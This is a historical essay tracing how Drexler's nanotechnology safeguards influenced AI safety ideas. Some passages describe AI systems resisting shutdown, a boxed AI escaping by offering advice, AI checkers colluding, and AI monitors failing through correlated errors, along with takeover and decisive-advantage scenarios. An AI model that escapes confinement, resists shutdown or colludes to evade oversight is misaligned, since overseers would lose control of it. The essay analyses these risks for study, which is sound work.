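Drexler distinguished accidents, in which a machine does harm nobody intended, from abuse, in which somebody uses it to do harm. He worried most about abuse by governments. A state with assemblers could make huge numbers of weapons within days, including programmable "germs", and AI systems could design the weapons and plan the war. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country but are not much use for running one, whereas nanomachines and AI could be used for both. Software that understood speech could let a state listen to everybody without employing half the population to do it.

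Drexler also thought an oppressive state might get rid of people rather than control them. States have always needed workers and soldiers, which gives even brutal rulers some reason to keep most of their subjects alive. With assemblers making goods and AI replacing engineers, administrators and even leaders, that reason would disappear. As Drexler put it in a later chapter, totalitarian states "needing neither workers nor soldiers might well discard most of the population". This could happen even if the machines worked as their owners intended.

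Drexler was less worried about democracies. He thought that if democratic governments no longer needed people, they would just stop using them as taxpayers and bureaucrats. He pointed out that these governments can already imprison and kill their citizens, and that people live with this because such governments are "fairly tame and stable". But democracies have always depended on their citizens for money, labour and soldiers, so their good behaviour so far is poor evidence of how they would behave without that dependence.

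### Safeguards for buying time

Most of Drexler's proposals respond to the same problem, which is that dangerous replicators would become possible some time before a defence against them. A dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system able to stop all such replicators, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system, and the defence would also have to be built with assemblers. Drexler addressed his safeguards to the *leading force*, his name for whichever group first develops assemblers. He expected a government or an alliance to control it.

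The first safeguard was isolation. The leading force could keep its replicators behind several walls or in laboratories in space. O'Neill had wanted people to live in space, whereas Drexler proposed using it for quarantine. Drexler thought simple replicators would be fairly easy to contain, because they would have no intelligence and nobody would have designed them to escape. Designers could also give them a counter that stopped them after a set number of copies, much as the NASA team had proposed for its lunar factories, or make them depend on synthetic "vitamins" found only in the laboratory.

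Drexler also argued that replicators need not be able to evolve. They could carry several copies of their instructions, compare them to correct errors, and shut down before damage built up. Random changes make most computer programs fail, so natural selection would have few working variants to select from. Living things are good at evolving partly because they have inherited machinery that helps them do it, such as sexual reproduction, and engineers could leave that out. This is a reasonable reply to the NASA team's fear that factories would evolve to favour their own copies, but it wouldn't stop a person who wants a replicator to spread.

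Drexler proposed *limited assemblers* as a safeguard against theft and abuse. The public would get machines that made houses, cars or toothbrushes but could not make weapons or unrestricted copies of themselves. Only someone with special assembler-built tools could reprogram them. If such machines made everyone rich, fewer people would have a reason to steal an unlimited assembler or develop their own.

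Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely, so Drexler designed a *sealed assembler laboratory*. It would be about the size of a thumb and would plug into a computer. The workspace at its centre would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers. Layers of sensors, a demolition charge and a thick diamond shell would surround it. Any attempt to break in or out would set off the charge and heat the contents beyond the melting point of every known material, while the shell contained the explosion. Fine wires would carry power and data, letting information out but not devices. A user could build a voracious replicator inside and study it safely. Once useful designs passed a public safety review, limited assemblers could make them outside.

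The sealed laboratory's weakness was that someone could perfect a dangerous replicator inside and take the plans out. The plans would be harmless only as long as nobody outside had an unlimited assembler to build from them, so the scheme depended on the leading force keeping its monopoly.

The leading force could prolong its monopoly by destroying its records of how it made the first assemblers. The protein machines used for that step would soon be obsolete, so losing their designs would not slow the force's later work, but rivals would have to start from scratch. Drexler called these measures delaying tactics. He thought only policing on a totalitarian scale could permanently prevent independent development, and that such policing would be about as dangerous as what it prevented.

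Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, complained that popular fears of gray goo came from a misreading of the book, where he had explained that sensibly designed replicators would be "useful but harmless". He was right about accidents, as the safeguards above show. But the 1986 chapters also discuss replicators that someone designs badly or designs to kill, and he proposed his most ambitious safeguard because of those replicators.

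### Active shields

An *active shield* would be an automated defence made of nanomachines that hunted down dangerous replicators, as white blood cells hunt bacteria. Drexler wanted to develop shields through contests in which engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would pit threats against defences inside sealed laboratories. The best shields would then be tested in Earthlike environments in space.

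Nobody could describe either the threats or the shields in detail, so Drexler argued from defences that already work. Immune systems have fought off invading replicators for ages, and armies and police forces often succeed too. In each case, he wrote, the two sides use similar machinery, and the defenders fight on home ground, with prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge. He saw no reason why assemblers should take these advantages away.

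These examples show that defence against replicators is possible, but Drexler needed a defence that almost never fails. Immune systems often fail, and when one does, an animal dies but its species survives, whereas a single failure of a shield around the biosphere might be irreversible. Suppose a shield stops 99.9 percent of dangerous releases, each independently of the others. That rate would be good for an immune system, but over 1,000 releases the chance of at least one getting through is about 63 percent. Natural germs are also an easier test than weapons would be, because a germ that kills every host dies out with them, and a person designing a weapon may not care if that happens.

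Drexler knew that shields would face enemies who could think, and he relied on the leading force's head start to counter them. If its automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, in one year it could build shields "based on a million years' worth of engineering advance". A lead that size might well overcome the attacker's advantage in simplicity. But the argument then rests on fast, trustworthy AI, and the immune system is mostly an illustration. Safety from nanotechnology would depend on first solving the book's other problem, how to make thinking machines trustworthy.

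Immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and a shield might do the same on a larger scale. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas concluded in 2000 that countermeasures should be feasible but would take considerable effort to develop and deploy. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who wanted researchers to give up such technologies, replied that a shield seemed too "outlandishly dangerous" for anyone to deploy. Neither had a design to test, so they disagreed mostly about how far to trust a powerful automatic system that has to act without waiting for permission.

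### Who should lead?

In "Strategies and Survival", Drexler asks whether anyone could stop the research. He considers the alternatives and gives a reason to reject each as a complete answer.

| Strategy | Drexler's objection |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers refrain | Others carry on the work |
| One country suppresses the research | A more repressive state takes the lead |
| A worldwide ban | Ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to the dangerous work in small steps, and inspectors could not find microscopic machines or hidden software |
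| One power suppresses research by force | It would have to conquer rivals with nuclear weapons, then restrain itself and watch the whole world for ever |
| The democracies race ahead alone | The Soviet Union would find out and might attack while it still could |
| A balance of power | With fast replicators or advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal" |
| Joint development with the Soviet bloc | Both sides would have fearsome weapons and neither would have a shield |

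Drexler's own plan combined parts of several strategies. He wrote that the democracies together were already the leading force and should keep a large enough lead to proceed with caution. They should delay particular dangers, use the time gained to build shields, and keep their institutions as open as possible so that opponents had less to fear. They might even invite the Soviets to take part. As a model, he described a space-based missile defence that would fire only at huge launches, whoever made them, and so protect both sides without threatening either.

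The two chapters are hard to reconcile on how to treat rivals. In "Strategies and Survival" the democracies avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. But in "Engines of Destruction" Drexler expects the leading force to have an overwhelming military advantage and, if the outcome of an arms race is in doubt, to ensure that no opponent catches up. Shields would then face only what someone could build in secret "within the protected territory", not the resources of half a continent. So the shields are most plausible if the leading force dominates its rivals, which would do little to reassure them.

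Mark Gubrud later made a related objection in a paper in the Foresight Institute's archives. He argued that pursuing "peace through strength" without considering alternatives would set the world on course for another world war, and that if assemblers were feasible, countries would ultimately need an integrated international security system. He admitted that the arms control and verification he had in mind would take unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if nations kept threatening one another. Drexler had already argued that verification would not work.

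Drexler worried about who would decide whether a replicator, a shield or an AI system was safe. He proposed public "fact forums", based on an idea from Arthur Kantrowitz, a Foresight advisor. Advocates for each side would cross-examine one another before a technical panel, which would report on the facts and leave policy to others.

### Making AI trustworthy

For AI itself, Drexler relied mainly on redundancy. He asked readers to imagine a bridge that needs five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables, the bridge would last about ten years. With ten, it would fall only if six were broken at once, and he estimated that it would probably last more than ten million years. If parts fail independently, adding more of them can make a system exponentially safer.

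Drexler pointed out that spare copies do not help if they all have the same design mistake. He gave two remedies, thorough testing and *design diversity*. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, had proposed having several programmers write the same program separately, then running all the versions together and letting them vote. If one version made an error, the rest would outvote it.

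Drexler expected an advanced AI to have many parts, some suggesting ideas and others criticising them. Parts that rejected a plan on ethical grounds would act as a conscience. He borrowed from a proposal by William Kornfeld and Carl Hewitt of MIT, who wanted AI programs to work like a scientific community, with proposers, supporters and critics. An AI system built for engineering might not resemble a mind. In an "Agora" system, named after the Greek marketplace, many specialized programs would sell one another services, such as suggesting a design change or analysing it. Different people would write the programs and the system would run on many machines, so it would be hard for any group to seize.

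Drexler noted that constitutions already use divided institutions to restrain governments that are more powerful than any individual. He argued that people would do the same with intelligent machines and "use them to check and balance one another". He inferred that "AI systems can control AI systems" from the way institutions control other institutions.

### Do separate designs fail separately?

John Knight and Nancy Leveson presented the first serious test of design diversity at a conference in July 1985, before the book came out. They recall this in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which they wrote because supporters of the method disputed their work. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar signals called for launching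 an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, several students forgot that three points on a straight line can be in two different orders relative to the point used as a corner. The researchers suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, and that different people make mistakes there. Without dismissing voting as useless, they concluded that it may be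 much less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. Among 48 programs they found 429 cases of joint failure, against 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting still helped. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and more than two-thirds of the groups never failed. But with independent failures, which Drexler's ten-million-year bridge assumes, the average group would have failed less than once per million tests.

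Machines that check other machines have the same problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are their separate error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of false claims will together miss 1 percent if ρ is zero, but 3.3 percent if it is 0.26. That was the average correlation the authors measured, with one method of reading the models' internal states, between language models from different families. Within a family it was 0.36. Choosing models from different families hardly reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method the share rose slightly. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*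 (2025), models' mistakes also become more alike as the models become more capable, which is awkward for a plan that depends on very capable systems checking one another.

Drexler's other remedy, testing, also has limits. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. To show that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours, someone would have to run them for about a billion hours.

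All of this evidence concerns mistakes about facts or code, where a right answer exists and the programs are designed to find it. Goals are harder, because designers who share a mistaken idea of what a machine's goals should be will build the same mistake into every version, however differently they write the software. For example, ten separately designed robots that all take orders as literally as the NASA team's bulldozer driver would all vote to drive over the parked cars.

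Unlike neighbouring cables, two AI systems with goals of their own might gain a good deal by covering for each other. Checks and balances work among officials partly because the officials want different things and can benefit from exposing one another. Drexler's plan needs the same sort of rivalry among AI systems, which separate design alone would not guarantee.

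## Which safeguards proposed for nanotechnology were later proposed for AI?

At a NASA-sponsored symposium on far-off technologies in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge considered applying one of Drexler's safeguards to AI, but rejected the idea. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), also include a plan for surveying and eventually colonizing the Milky Way. In his paper, Vinge predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He called this event the Singularity.

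### Containment

According to Vinge, Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming but thought people could keep them within "rules or physical confinement" and use their results safely. That describes Drexler's plans for replicators better than his plans for AI. He meant the sealed laboratory in *Engines of Creation* for assemblers, and his main safeguard for thinking machines was to have many of them check one another. Vinge's citation of Drexler is still clear evidence that an idea passed from one debate to the other.

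Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house with only a limited data link to their captors. He had little doubt that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the captors could, within some years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

Ten years for this prisoner would be just over five minutes for the captors. If a captor took one minute to type a question, the prisoner would wait almost two years for it. The two sides could exchange only a few messages in those ten years, so the prisoner would have to choose them extremely well and could not simply wear the captors down. A longer confinement would allow a real conversation. Three weeks for the captors, for example, would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner.

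Vinge assumed that the prisoner would want to get out, as people usually do, but he gave no reason why a machine would. He also assumed that the captors would act on advice without knowing where it would lead. This is easier to accept, because captors who could foresee every consequence would hardly need the adviser. They could protect themselves by asking only for answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs, or by pausing the machine between questions, which would remove its advantage in speed but not any advantage in intelligence. Vinge thought speed was the lesser danger. He called a mind that was merely fast "weakly superhuman" and doubted that a dog's mind running for a thousand years would reach any human insight.

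*Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version for *Whole Earth Review*, omits the advice and has the prisoner simply find "a way to escape". The original wording was better, because the advice is what makes an AI harder to confine than a replicator. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a 1991 book by Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, returns to the sealed laboratory, which lets nothing out "except for information". For a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a centimetre of wall is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a simple replicator cannot use the data wires. An AI's useful product is information, so its owners can narrow that channel but cannot close it without losing what they built the machine for.

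Vinge objected to rules because of competition, rather than because a machine would break them. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Drexler had used similar reasoning against bans on research, but he believed that a group far enough ahead of its rivals would have time to be careful. If both were right, confinement would last only as long as the group practising it kept its lead.

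AI researchers had reasons of their own to think about containment and shutdown. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes an argument that I. J. Good made in 1970, sixteen years before *Engines of Creation*. Good thought people might be unable to switch off an "ultraintelligent" machine because it could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. He concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's motivation. Computer security researchers studied containment separately. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of stopping a program from leaking its users' data.

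Later writers called the containment of AI "boxing". Their proposals generally involve running a system on isolated computers, limiting what it can read and send, and shutting it down if it triggers an alarm. Many see boxing as a temporary measure for testing a system, much as Drexler saw his safeguards as ways to buy time. This similarity doesn't show that they took the idea from Drexler, since they could have drawn on Good or Lampson instead.

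### A decisive lead

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that the leading force, the first group to develop assemblers, would hold "a concentration of power greater than any in history" and would need checks and balances. The 1991 book described a less orderly scenario. In Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, Japan leads in nanotechnology, Europe resents it, the United States is catching up, and military strategists play war games and "come away shaken".

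Mark Gubrud, the critic of "peace through strength", worked out the arms race in more detail in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, his paper for Foresight's 1997 conference. He supposed that replicators might copy themselves in as little as 15 minutes. A country that started one generation late would then have about half its rival's forces. More generally, if production doubles every time T, a lead of length L multiplies the leader's forces by

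2^(L/T).

If self-copying machines double in number every 15 minutes, a side with a four-hour lead has 65,536 times as many as its rival. If they take a year to double, a one-day lead gives it only about 0.2 percent more. Drexler's claim that a day's lag could be fatal therefore depends on very fast copying. The advantage might not last, because growth slows when raw materials run short, and Gubrud thought this could happen within hours. The laggard could then catch up in numbers, so the leader would have a strong reason to attack first.

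Gubrud doubted that any country would get "such a decisive lead". He thought the cost of arriving early would rise so steeply that even a huge programme would gain only a few years. He also expected nuclear weapons to deter an attack until nanotechnology was very refined, and thought democratic leaders would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war. But he thought fear of such a lead would be enough to start an arms race. Drexler wanted the democracies to stay ahead, whereas Gubrud expected several roughly equal powers and so called for a single global security regime.

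Gubrud's paper also probably contains the first use of the term "artificial general intelligence". He defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any industrial or military task that needs human intelligence. Under his definition, it need not be conscious or work like a brain. His main worry was a fully automated war machine that leaders could order into action "without delay or resistance". He argued that AI could produce this danger even if assemblers never worked, since a fully automated industry could also build more of itself, though more slowly than assemblers would.

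Gubrud's paper, which cites both Drexler and Vinge, extends the arms-race argument from nanotechnology to AI. The term "artificial general intelligence" spread among AI researchers after Shane Legg suggested it to his colleague Ben Goertzel about five years later, apparently without knowing that Gubrud had already used it.

Nick Bostrom introduced the two terms that AI researchers now use for these ideas. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a machine. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as one large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A group with such an advantage could decline to use it, and a singleton could form by treaty. Gubrud's global regime might well count as a singleton.

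Bostrom's argument about AI also compares the length of a lead with the speed of growth. In past races to develop important technologies, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead would probably be decisive if an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, but much less so if this took decades. The main change from Drexler, whose leading force was a group of people with powerful tools, is that the AI itself might gain control. Helping a responsible group to win would then be of little use unless the group could also control the AI it had built.

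Bostrom had written about Drexler's book, and both men later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But the idea of world domination through AI predates both men's work. In a 1966 passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a writer named Cade predicts that nations led by intelligent machines will dominate the others, ending in "a single supreme central authority". Drexler may have influenced how Bostrom framed the problem, but Bostrom could have encountered the idea through writing on AI alone.

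### Professional rules

In February 1999 Foresight and a sister organization, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft rules for people working on molecular nanotechnology. Drexler, Peterson, Bennett and Merkle took part. The rules clearly derive from the 1986 book, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* identifies as the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

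By 2004, the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* had become three scorecards, one each for professionals, industry and governments. Users scored themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule, with a maximum of 40 for a company and 55 for a government. The rules kept Drexler's idea of making replicators depend on something that only people could supply. Companies were also supposed to encrypt the instructions for their manufacturing machines and keep audit trails. Firms that followed the rules would get cheaper insurance.

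The guidelines also advised manufacturers against using replicators. A factory could combine many specialized machines, none of which could copy itself, and a machine removed from the factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". This was a considerable retreat from the assembler of *Engines of Creation*. Jacobstein (2006) still warned in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that a determined group might build replicators as weapons, and he wanted monitoring and defences as well as professional ethics.

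The drafters relied mostly on self-regulation. They argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban might leave the technology to the 0.01 percent who ignored it, and as a group they endorsed no treaty. Their precedent was the US National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources. Privately funded laboratories had voluntarily submitted their research plans for review under those guidelines.

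In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, brought AI researchers together at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where they produced 23 principles for AI. The institute chose the site to recall a 1975 meeting there, at which biologists discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA before the National Institutes of Health issued its guidelines. The nanotechnology rules and the AI principles were thus both modelled on the response to recombinant DNA, which could explain much of the resemblance between them.

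One Asilomar principle does resemble Foresight's rules, in that it calls for strict controls on AI systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Another is that designers should make sure the goals of highly autonomous systems agree with human values. Foresight had no such rule for replicators because it did not expect them to have goals.

### Why rules for replicators are easier to write

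An engineer could check many of Foresight's rules by examining a design. One design goal in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* is that a replicator should be unable to evolve new structures or abilities. Foresight proposed preventing such evolution by encoding the replicator's instructions so that any copying error would scramble them. This restriction doesn't make the replicator less useful to its owner, because every copy is meant to be identical.

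A replicator can do its job without any intelligence, but an AI system is useful largely because it finds solutions that its makers did not foresee. Lenat, for example, needed EURISKO to design his war-game fleets because he did not know which ones would win. A rule against acquiring new abilities would stop an AI from learning. Its makers can forbid particular results, but they cannot list every way a capable system might bring them about. They would also have to guess what a very capable AI might try when designing a wall to contain it, whereas engineers can design one for a replicator whose abilities they know.

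Nanotechnology would face some of this problem too. An active shield would have to recognise weapons that nobody had seen before, so its designers could not fix all of its responses in advance. Jacobstein admitted that skilled attackers might reprogram one. A useful shield would probably raise many of the same questions as an AI.

### Systems that check one another

Drexler himself carried the idea of machines checking one another into later AI work. In 1988 he and Mark Miller, a computer scientist who later joined the Monterey workshop, wrote a paper on computing systems organized as markets, which the Effective Altruism Forum's profile *Eric Drexler* lists among his works. Three decades later, at the Future of Humanity Institute, he published *Reframing Superintelligence: Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*.

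In that 2019 report, Drexler questioned the assumption that very capable AI must take the form of a single agent pursuing its own long-term goals. He expected many separate services instead, each with a limited task and limited resources. One might propose designs for a new AI system, another train it, and others test it. Together they could automate AI research and build new services as needed. The collection could match the abilities of a superintelligent agent without any part of it pursuing long-term goals for the world.

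Drexler had already made a similar argument about nanotechnology. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular manufacturing did not need self-replicating assemblers, because a factory of specialized machines would be simpler and more efficient. In both fields he first described a powerful, self-contained machine and ways to guard against it, and later argued that nobody needed to build it. In *About the Author*, Drexler presents his current approach to AI as building on his work in molecular engineering.

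In 1986 Drexler expected AI systems to have aims of their own, and other systems would have to hold them in check. In 2019 he wanted to avoid giving most systems such aims, and used checking as an additional protection. He also proposed guarding against collusion by giving systems different training and information, keeping them from remembering earlier exchanges, and rewarding some for finding faults in the work of others. These measures would make collusion harder, but they would do less about unintentional mistakes that several systems share, which were the weakness in his original plan.

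Vinge's objection to rules also applies to this proposal. Customers may prefer an agent that can pursue a goal for months over a set of services that people have to direct, and AI companies now sell agents. Drexler could reply that an agent can still work on a limited task and hand parts of it to other programs. His proposal shows that powerful AI need not be a single agent with broad goals, but it does not show that companies will avoid building one.

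Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter from a book by Peterson, Miller and Allison Duettmann, applies the same principle to active shields, a term it credits to *Engines of Creation*. But the chapter rejects the dominant leader on whom Drexler's shields had depended. It warns that a world government strong enough to stop every attack would attract people who wanted to seize it, and that its failure could bring down civilization. It proposes that many parties together deploy a "mutually suspicious" system, with enough combined force to stop any part that goes wrong.

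Their shield would need an enormous amount of surveillance. To protect privacy, its sensors would encrypt what they collected and reveal it only when they detected agreed signs of an attack, much as a sniffer dog signals explosives without revealing what else is in a bag. ThinThread, an earlier attempt at something similar, is a discouraging precedent. William Binney of the US National Security Agency built the prototype, which would have kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually used a system without those protections.

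The chapter by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann mostly concerns weapons, robots, biotechnology and nanotechnology, and leaves AI to the next chapter. They do suggest that open designs could let people inspect how a shield, or a future AI agent, would make decisions. But they have no simple answer to the danger Gubrud described, that whoever fears being second will want to strike first. They add that a balanced system would require the United States and China to give up considerable military power.

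## Why did the first AI safety organization want to build AI quickly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 27 July 2000. It was the first organization to work on AI safety. The founders planned to build a superintelligence themselves within about ten years, a very different policy from the one they and the institute later became known for. Yudkowsky, who was then twenty, thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone unless a machine more intelligent than people arrived in time to prevent it.

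### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky came to AI through the earlier movements. According to a 2025 *New Statesman* profile, he discovered transhumanism in *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's book about cryonicists, space colonists and nanotechnologists, and learned of the Singularity from Vinge. In 1999 he started an email list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, and he described the extropians' list as its "original parent".

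In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he had lived with the prospect of nanotechnology since he was eleven and hoped to be "the Drexler of transhuman AI". He listed Gubrud's paper on nanotechnology and international security among the arguments that had convinced him. For most resemblances between the two fields, there is no evidence this good that an idea passed from one to the other.

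He was more pessimistic about nanotechnology than the people he learned from. In *Re: Major Technologies*, a January 1999 post to the extropians' list, he predicted that its first uses would be "entirely destructive". He thought researchers at Foresight or at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, would naively publish their results, and somebody would use those results to reduce the Earth to gray goo. Another member of the list, Billy Brown, replied that the people at Foresight had thought hard about how to avoid this.

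That March, Yudkowsky posted estimates to the list, which a member called den Otter (1999) quoted in his reply, *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it". He thought "nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnological weapons, would realistically come before 2015 and might come as early as 2003. A seed AI would far surpass human intelligence in 2020 realistically, and in 2006 at best. On his realistic dates, AI would arrive at least five years too late to prevent a nanowar.

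In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky explained that he chose such dates by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology, he started from Drexler's guess of 2015, quoted in a 1995 magazine article, and moved it to about 2010 because of recent breakthroughs and investment. He put AI at 2020 and the uploading of human minds into computers at 2040. He thought uploading was too far behind to catch up, but that money and effort could speed up AI fairly easily. In April 1999, when another member preferred to enhance human intelligence, he answered that he was "in a bigger hurry".

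He expected war because he thought nanotechnological weapons would lack the built-in limits that had helped prevent the use of nuclear weapons. He predicted that powerful organizations would develop the new weapons as quickly as possible and use them for blackmail or attack, while individuals tried to seize control of them. But he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to picture and could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, which left too little support for a forecast of probable extinction within about fifteen years.

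Yudkowsky was not confident that AI would be friendly either. Brown (1999) quoted him as calling it "a fifty-fifty coinflip" whether the "Powers", his word for superintelligences, would treat people well. He still thought good treatment by the Powers was about ten times as likely as all other happy outcomes combined. In his answer to den Otter, he concluded that people would do best to create an AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

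Den Otter instead wanted to delay the Singularity until he could become superintelligent himself. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which den Otter called "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated superintelligence. Den Otter planned to leave for Mars with the means to survive for at least ten years. Yudkowsky replied that the chance of a Mars colony was effectively zero, and that the most den Otter could hope for was "an O'Neill colony" that supported itself with nanotechnology. Another message in the thread expressed doubt that there was time even for a colony at L5.

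O'Neill had proposed space settlement as a future for most of humanity. Twenty-five years later, these extropians were discussing it as a lifeboat that would not be ready in time. Den Otter's escape plan was fanciful and rather selfish, but so far he has been right about which of the two technologies people should worry about more.

### The plan to build it first

Yudkowsky announced the *Plan* to the extropians on 1 January 2000, with a target date of 2010. He wrote in the document that 2005 would be better.

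Yudkowsky planned for volunteers to write an open-source AI program, whose code anyone could use and change. Companies would use early versions to find errors in ordinary software, and an industry would grow around the program, as one had around the Linux operating system. Eventually the program would become good enough at programming to redesign itself. His best existing example of such a program, called a seed AI, was EURISKO, which Drexler had also used to show what AI could do for engineering. A nonprofit institute would pay for the first prototype and later for time on rented supercomputers. He guessed the institute would need about $100,000 to get started and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.

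He treated government as an obstacle, and thought supporters should be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI development, or to evade the rules if they passed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China. This followed from his premise that nanotechnology was likely to destroy the world in about 2010. If so, a law that delayed AI by five years could kill everyone, even if it would otherwise be sensible.

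Yudkowsky also planned for losing the race. The first priority would be "survival stations", probably in space, where a group of people large enough to form a society could live until someone built an AI. He thought the most effective fallback was to design a seed AI in advance and run it on the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The program would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through many more possibilities. This complicates the idea of a race, because nanotechnology would also speed up AI, and might lead to an AI that its makers understood less well.

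*The next 100 months*, which Yudkowsky posted in October 1999, describes how he hoped things would go. At nine in the morning on 8 January 2008, a seed AI running on the world's spare computers starts to rewrite itself wholesale. At ten it takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement and uses it to make an assembler. By eleven, assemblers have quietly spread through the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity occurs all over the planet, with "No time to panic". Hardly anyone outside the institute has any warning. Except for the AI's good intentions, the scenario closely resembles what Drexler and Gubrud feared.

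Yudkowsky's expected date for AI moved closer over the next two years.

| Written | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| March 1999 | Realistically 2020, at best 2006 | War before 2015, at the earliest 2003 |
| January 2000 | 2020 at the current rate; target 2010 | About 2010 at the current rate |
| January 2001 | About 2008, possibly as late as 2020 | Faster progress than he had expected |

He explained the last change in *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001). His main reason was that he thought he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a network of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000. Another reason was the speed of progress in nanotechnology. This made him want AI sooner, but it would not make AI arrive sooner unless it led to better computers. He seems to have let the date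 by which he wanted AI influence his forecast of when it would arrive.

By the time the institute opened, Yudkowsky had dropped the open-source industry in favour of a private research team, but he kept his ties to the nanotechnology movement. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he rushed out the May 2000 version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* in time for a Foresight Institute gathering. In 2001 Foresight published his announcement that the Singularity Institute could take tax-deductible donations, and called him a "Senior Associate". The inventor Ray Kurzweil had the same title, so it did not mean that Yudkowsky worked there. The announcement gave the institute's long-term purpose as building the seed AI that "becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". Readers could join a Singularity group at Foresight's gathering that weekend.

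### Which technology should come first?

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, Nick Bostrom made a more careful argument about the order in which technologies should be developed. He accepted that superintelligence was dangerous, but argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually. If it came early, it could reduce other dangers, for example by shortening the period between the first harmful replicators and adequate defences against them. Early nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer.

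The argument is an example of what Bostrom calls *differential technological development*, the principle that people should slow down technologies that increase existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. Drexler had argued that nobody could permanently stop a technology that many groups could develop. Bostrom's principle avoids this problem because it requires only some influence over which technology arrives first.

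To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose nanotechnology has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone and AI has a 20 percent chance. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and their chance is 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent. If AI comes first, and a safe AI would remove the danger from nanotechnology, people only have to survive AI, and their chance is 80 percent.

The catch is that hurrying may make the AI more dangerous. Let n be the risk from nanotechnology, a the risk from an AI that its makers develop without hurrying, and h the risk from one they develop in a hurry. Hurrying then improves the chance of survival only if

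1 − h > (1 − n)(1 − a).

With the numbers above, hurrying is worse if it raises the AI risk above 44 percent.

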